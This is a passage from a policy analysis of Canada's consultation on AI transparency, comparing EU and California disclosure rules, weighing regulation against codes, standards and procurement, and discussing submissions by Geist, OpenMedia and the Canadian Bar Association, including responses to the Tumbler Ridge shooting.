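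In California, the leading developers were publishing long system cards before SB 53, so their latest cards can't show what the law changed. They do show that the reporting duty fits existing practice only loosely. For example, Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has no chapter on intended uses, one of the few things a transparency report must include. This doesn't prove a violation, because Anthropic may state the intended uses elsewhere on its website, and the law may not cover the model. To check, a reader has to search several documents and guess whether the company used enough computing power for the law to apply.

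South Korea's grace period leaves little to report on enforcement there.

### Should Canada copy Europe?

Global News' *Europe's new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026) covers the European notice and labelling rules that began in August. The easiest option would be to copy none of them and rely on what companies already publish for other governments. The same models are sold in Toronto and Paris, the main documents are in English, and ISED acknowledges that developers publish safety frameworks partly because foreign laws require them. A separate Canadian format would add work and might not give the public any new facts. Canadian developers that sell in Europe already have to follow the European rules, because the EU's AI Act covers providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

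This would work fairly well for training data and catastrophic risk, because those documents are public, but badly for business buyers. The European documentation on capabilities and limitations goes to companies that build on a model, and a Canadian vendor with no European business has no clear right to it. A developer might give every customer the same documentation, or give Canadians a shorter version.

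Foreign lawmakers can also change their rules without considering Canada. The EU postponed its most useful duty less than a week before it was due to start, and California may change its definitions after next year's review. If a European training summary turned out to be false, the Commission could fine the company, but a Canadian author who had relied on the summary would have no equivalent regulator to complain to.

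Copying the whole EU Act would solve some of these problems, and exporters could use one set of documents for both markets. But Canada would also take on the difficulties that caused the delay, because European companies were facing detailed duties before the standards explaining how to meet them were ready. Canada has fewer people to write such standards, and its smaller market gives companies less reason to follow them.

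Canada has already failed once to pass a broad AI law, Bill C-27. In Future of Good's *A race to regulate*, an interviewee named Samson blames the bill's breadth, saying it "was trying to do too much" by combining AI with privacy. The same article gives the federal government's view that existing laws, such as the Criminal Code and the Competition Act, already address some of the risks. Not everyone in Parliament sees Europe as a model. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper asks a witness about the reputation of the EU's AI Act as the "gold standard" and suggests that the witness does not share that opinion.

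Even if Canada copied all of the European rules, chatbot users would still not learn from them about invented court decisions, which is the best argument against doing so. The strongest part of the Act, its list of what the instructions must contain, applies only to high-risk systems. Canada could borrow that list without the high-risk classification and ask developers of widely used chatbots to state how accurate their products are at a few common tasks, how they measured this, and what makes the results worse. It could also adopt California's rule that a developer may put the information in a document it already publishes. A company already prepared for Europe and California would then have to add perhaps two pages for Canada, with results in English and French.

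## What respondents wanted and the choice between law, standards and voluntary codes

ISED named six kinds of action the government could take on information about AI systems: regulation, guidance and codes of conduct, standards and technical solutions, research, literacy programs, and procurement requirements (conditions a government sets on what it buys). It expects an effective approach to combine several of these and to depend on the risk and the setting. It did not say whom each one would bind or how it would be enforced.

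### How each instrument would work

Suppose the government wants people to know how often a popular chatbot invents Canadian court decisions. The table shows how each instrument could produce that figure, based on how such instruments normally work.

| Instrument | How it could produce the figure | Whom it would bind | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Companies have to test the chatbot and publish the result | Every company the law covers | Orders and fines from a regulator |
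| Guidance and codes | Companies promise to publish the result | Companies that sign | Public criticism, or removal from the list of signatories |
| Standards and technical solutions | Experts agree on a test, and companies or auditors run it | Nobody, unless a law, contract or certificate requires the standard | Auditors can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Research | Scientists test the chatbot themselves and publish the result | Those who accept the funding | Conditions on the funding |
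| Literacy programs | Teachers and librarians explain the problem and how to check a citation | Nobody | None |
| Procurement | Departments ask for the figure before they buy | Companies that want government contracts | Rejection of the bid, or penalties under the contract |

Regulation is the only one of the six that can force an unwilling company to publish something, but it also needs the most preparation. A law that required only "an error rate on legal questions" would let each developer choose an easy test. If Parliament wrote the test into the law, it would have to amend the law whenever the test became outdated. The usual solution is to put the duty in the law and the test in regulations or a standard. Collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no office in Canada would still be hard, although a developer with many paying Canadian customers has a reason to comply.

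A standard is a document in which companies, governments and other experts agree on how to make or measure something. It does not itself give the public information about a product, but it can make test results comparable. In its chapter on AI agents, ISED describes an early example in which independent firms test agents against published security and risk standards before customers start using them, and monitor the agents afterwards. Customers can then compare agents from different vendors on the same terms. An auditor could test legal chatbots this way with, say, 300 questions in English and 300 in French.

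Most of the technical solutions in the discussion paper, such as hidden watermarks, mark AI-generated content. A comparable tool for capabilities and limitations might be a small machine-readable file that states a product's version, the cutoff date of its information and its latest test results. A law library could then get an automatic alert when a vendor changed the model.

Literacy programs don't produce information about any particular product. ISED mentions several, such as those of the national AI institutes and Canadian Heritage's Digital Citizen Initiative, when it discusses how people can recognize misleading content. But a lesson such as "look up every case before you cite it" applies to all chatbots and stays true after every update, unlike most error rates.

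Procurement requirements could take effect sooner than a new law. A federal department buying a legal research tool could ask for test results in both official languages and for the right to publish them. The published results would also help law firms considering the same tool. These requirements would not cover free chatbots whose developers sell nothing to the government, and many people without lawyers probably get invented cases from free chatbots.

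### What the press said Ottawa was considering

HR Reporter wrote that the government was "considering whether to require AI developers to publish standardized documentation", similar to model cards. ISED's wording doesn't go that far. ISED attributes the idea of standard templates to "some observers" and also gives the opposing view. Separately, in a question to the public, it lists "regulatory measures" among examples of government action. ISED didn't combine the two into a proposal for mandatory standardized documentation, though the government may eventually choose that.

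Other early accounts were more careful. Hemmadi wrote that the measures "could" make more information about AI systems' capabilities public. Miller Thomson advised companies that the results could inform future legislation, regulation or mandatory standards. Companies therefore had good reason to respond, but they did not yet need to rewrite their model cards, because no Canadian format exists.

### Tumbler Ridge and the proposed AI Transparency Act

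Only a few of the submissions are public, because respondents had to post them themselves. The main ones are from Geist, OpenMedia and the Canadian Bar Association (CBA), which represents lawyers. No large AI developer or national business association seems to have published a response, so the public debate lacks the views of most of the companies that would have to write the documents.

Geist proposed a new law, an AI Transparency Act, partly in response to a mass shooting. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police. According to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the company had concluded that the activity did not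 pose an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and said afterwards he was disappointed.

In March, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*, argued that neither the Online Harms Act, an earlier proposal for regulating internet platforms, nor existing models for AI legislation suited the problem. He suggested an AI Transparency Act instead. In his September submission, Geist gave it three pillars:

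- Companies would have to publish their safety and escalation policies. An escalation policy says when staff should review a user's activity or report it to the police.
- The law would provide transparency about the works in AI training data.
- Annual reports would disclose how often governments and law enforcement agencies demand information about users.

These pillars have little to do with what an AI system can and cannot do. Under the first, users could learn what may happen if they write about violence. Under the second, a novelist could learn whether a developer used her book. The third concerns privacy. Someone asking a chatbot about a condominium repair would not learn from any of them how often it invents tribunal decisions. A published safety policy might describe how a company tests its models before release, but users would still not have the results.

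Only the second pillar, a form of input transparency, falls clearly within ISED's area on information about AI systems. The need for it depends partly on whether existing copyright law works. In its submission to the earlier consultation on the AI strategy, the Canadian Bar Association described Canada's copyright rules on text and data mining (copying many works so that software can analyse them) as relatively balanced. The rules allow some copying for research and private study while protecting creators. Even if that is right, a writer can't enforce her rights without knowing that a developer copied her work.

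Besides setting out the pillars, Geist's submission responds to each of ISED's five areas. Geist sees transparency as the starting point for any AI regulation and links its absence to low public trust. His pillars do have a practical advantage, since companies can disclose rules they already have more easily than they can measure error rates. OpenAI already had an escalation threshold when it decided not to call the police, and could have published it with little effort. A developer required to publish an error rate for legal questions would first have to measure it, then measure it again after the next update.

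It is harder to say whether publishing the policy would have changed anything in Tumbler Ridge. Critics could have objected to the word "imminent" before the shooting, and OpenAI might have relaxed its threshold. But publishing a bad policy doesn't stop a company from following it.

### Disclosure or a duty to act

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, drew a different lesson from the shooting. It argued that Solomon should not have needed to summon anyone, because if Canada had created an online safety regulator with authority over chatbots, the government would already have known how companies flag dangerous content, when they contact the police, and how they handle cases that cross borders. This is also an argument for disclosure, but to a regulator that could judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and the public would depend on its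 judgment.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, an Ontario think tank, favours voluntary standards that the government would develop with AI companies, police and health professionals. It warns that a strict duty to report would change the nature of technology providers. According to the commentary, OpenAI promised after the shooting to set up a direct line of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, have outside experts help review high-risk cases, and take a second look at past ones. Geist shares the concern about surveillance, and told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them".

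OpenAI's promises are weak evidence that voluntary standards are enough. BetaKit also reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser had threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have made the same promises without the threat.

OpenMedia's objection to relying on disclosure is broader and does not depend on the shooting. It asked the government to be careful about treating disclosure alone as the answer to every gap, because knowing more helps people only if they have a meaningful choice. It wants Canadians to be able to refuse consent, contest a decision made by an AI system and appeal to a human. It also wants a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative AI behaviour. To avoid disclosure fatigue, it recommends giving notices only when a consequential decision, the use of data or a human alternative is involved.

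OpenMedia made these recommendations in its sections on AI interaction and AI-generated content, but they also make sense for information about limitations. The credit union's notice about mortgage penalties, for example, is useful because the member can phone an employee to confirm the figure.

Rules on invented court decisions could require companies either to tell users about the problem or to prevent it. A disclosure rule could require a company to state whether its legal research tool checks that each cited case exists. A substantive rule could require the tool to run that check and leave out any case it can't find. The substantive rule would protect even users who don't read disclosures, and the technology for it already exists.

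But lawmakers can write a rule like that only when they know the remedy. A database check doesn't catch a real case that doesn't support the argument it's cited for, and no database could confirm a chatbot's opinion about a rash. Lawmakers can require disclosure without knowing the remedy, because a developer can report that its product often fails at a task before anyone knows how to fix it. Substantive duties therefore seem best for a few common failures with a known remedy, and disclosure for the rest. This fits ISED's view that transparency can help show where the government needs to intervene further.

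Liability law can also make companies disclose information. ISED doesn't list it among the instruments, but does describe a 2024 European directive that extends the rules on defective products to software, including AI. Under the directive, a company being sued must disclose relevant evidence if the claimant requests it. This happens only after the damage, and the information may reach only the claimant. Still, a company that expects to have to produce its test results in court has a reason to run the tests and keep the records.

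### Who would enforce a disclosure duty

OpenMedia argues that regulation will protect people's rights only if a strong and independent regulator enforces it. It objects to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission proposed in Bill C-36, saying the commission would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment. OpenMedia calls this a serious conflict of interest and wants the Privacy Commissioner to keep enforcing privacy rights in matters involving AI.

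The seriousness of the conflict would depend on how free the commission is to decide cases and publish findings, since a minister can be responsible for a body without having any say in its decisions. The concern still applies to information about AI systems, because the government wants many more businesses to use AI and an honest report on failures could slow adoption.

Keeping the Privacy Commissioner would solve only part of this problem. An invented court decision usually involves nobody's personal information, so a privacy regulator would have no obvious reason to investigate it. The Commissioner's published comments also predate the transparency consultation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025), a letter to Solomon dated October 31, 2025, says that a national strategy should foster public trust and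 promote innovation and economic sovereignty. An independent regulator may therefore also care about the AI industry's success.

The Competition Bureau already enforces the ban on misleading advertising, and Parliament could also have it check that companies have published the required facts. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has more relevant expertise but a different role. CIGI reported that Solomon would ask the institute to "examine OpenAI's model" and report back. A minister can keep such a report private, so it would not replace the independent enforcement that OpenMedia wants.

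### What "risk-based" means

CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) summarizes the submission from the Canadian Bar Association's privacy law and intellectual property sections. The association supports transparency but wants a "proportionate, risk-based approach". It would require disclosure of AI-generated content only where people would reasonably take the content to be authentic. It would not require a label if AI only helped to produce something without changing what it represents.

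The four key recommendations in the summary cover AI-generated content, AI interaction, incidents and agents. The recommendation on interaction comes closest to addressing what AI systems can and cannot do. The association says Canadians need clarity about "the acceptable limits of AI use", particularly where their rights may be affected and in medical, financial, public service, legal and employment settings. One way to provide that clarity would be to list tasks for which people should not rely on a chatbot.

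Business groups have also asked for a risk-based approach, but the clearest example is old and concerns AIDA. In its comments on the government's proposed amendments, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) said regulation should focus on the most sensitive applications and sectors. It found the list of high-impact uses too broad because the government hadn't linked them to particular harms or to a threshold of seriousness. It preferred a structured framework like the EU's. The chamber may have changed its mind since, particularly after Europe postponed its high-risk rules.

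OpenMedia also recommends risk tiers, but while the chamber wanted them to narrow the set of systems the law covers, OpenMedia wants rules that apply before harm occurs, including outright bans. If ISED's summary of responses reports broad support for a "risk-based approach", it will hide much of this disagreement.

General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify under any risk-based rule. A developer can truthfully describe its chatbot as a tool for drafting and answering questions, but someone can use it to prepare for a hearing. If risk depends on the intended use, the chatbot falls into a low tier and the rule doesn't cover the invented citations in ISED's own case study. A rule based on what large numbers of people actually do with a product would cover them. The Canadian Bar Association's principle, that disclosure should depend on whether AI affects people's ability to trust what they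 see, could justify such a rule, although the association developed it for images and text that someone might mistake for authentic.

### Binding duty or flexible code

In theory, voluntary disclosure could work without government pressure. The developer with the lowest error rate publishes it to attract customers. Customers become suspicious of the others, so the second-best developer publishes too, and eventually only the worst stays silent. This requires customers to notice who hasn't published. Business buyers may ask for the missing figure, but someone using a free chatbot probably won't. Each developer can also pick the test on which it does best, which makes the results harder to compare.

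Experience with voluntary disclosure fits this doubt. Several leading developers had not signed Canada's Voluntary Code by March 2025, and companies have become much less willing to write reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some developers that refused still publish long documents, so the problem is more that each company chooses what to include than that it publishes too little.

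The argument for flexibility is that lawmakers can't foresee which facts will matter. The first version of AIDA, written before ChatGPT came out, had no separate duties for general-purpose systems. A disclosure law written in 2026 might likewise be designed for chatbots just as people start to leave most tasks to agents.

Flexibility can also let companies negotiate weaker requirements. ISED gives the example of a European code of practice on AI-generated content, whose drafters removed or simplified some marking and labelling requirements after companies and others raised concerns about the burden of compliance. Some of those requirements may have been unnecessary, but a code that depends on companies' agreement can hardly require them to disclose a fact that most of them want to hide.

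Voluntary reporting works better when companies can share failures without being punished. ISED explains in its chapter on incidents that people in aviation can report safety problems confidentially and are protected from most liability, and that the whole industry learns from the data. A credit union could use a similar scheme to report that its chatbot quotes the wrong mortgage penalties, and other credit unions could check theirs. A duty to report publicly might make reports less candid, but under a confidential scheme borrowers would remain uninformed unless someone published at least a summary of the failures.

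Leaving everything to later rules also creates uncertainty for businesses. In 2024, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted the core of AIDA's scheme in the law itself so that companies could be certain of their obligations. Parliament could do this with a short, flexible law that lists a few facts widely used chatbots must state, including their results on recognized tests, and lets an expert body revise the tests each year. A revised voluntary code could try out the same list while the law was being prepared, which would also show how much the work costs.

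### One template or rules for each sector

A single template lets people compare products, but the facts that matter differ between sectors. A hospital buying tumour-detection software needs to know how many tumours the software misses and how many false alarms it raises. A law firm needs to know whether a research tool finds the leading case. Regulators who already supervise a sector are likely to ask better questions than officials who write one form for all sectors. ISED notes that laws on medical devices and motor vehicles can already cover some risks of AI in those products.

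Sector rules leave a gap for general chatbots, which are how most members of the public encounter AI. The same chatbot may answer questions about a rash and a court case, but neither a health regulator nor a law society (the provincial body that licenses lawyers) is responsible for it. Some sectors also fall under provincial authority, so a legal tool could face different requirements in Ontario and British Columbia. ISED did not suggest how to avoid this.

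These difficulties favour a short common form, with extra questions for products sold for a particular sector. The developer of a widely used general chatbot would complete the common form and report results for a few frequent tasks. A medical device manufacturer would add the facts that health regulators require. Applying the Canadian Bar Association's advice on incident reporting to the form would help prevent duplication. CBA National says the association wants new reporting rules coordinated with existing sectoral and privacy rules, "rather than layered on top" of them. A manufacturer that already states its software's accuracy on a medical device label could then refer to the label instead of writing a second document.

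The association recommends combining law, standards and voluntary measures. Its summary calls for risk-based notice for AI agents, clearer rules on liability, record-keeping and data protection, interoperable international standards, guidance, procurement requirements, research funding and better literacy programs. These cover nearly everything on ISED's list. The advice is sensible, but the association doesn't say what the government should do first or which parts should be compulsory.

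### Government statements since September

The government has not said which instruments it prefers for information about AI systems. The measures Solomon cited in Vancouver on November 10 were all already government policy when the consultation opened.

A transparency law remains possible. On the consultation page, ISED describes the AI strategy as a plan for new legislation, investments and programs over the next five years, but it doesn't promise such a law. Bills C-34 and C-36 would not require developers to publish how often their chatbots get facts wrong, so a general duty to do so would need an amendment or a new bill. While it decides whether to legislate, the government could have the institute test popular chatbots and publish the results, and could ask its own suppliers for the same figures.
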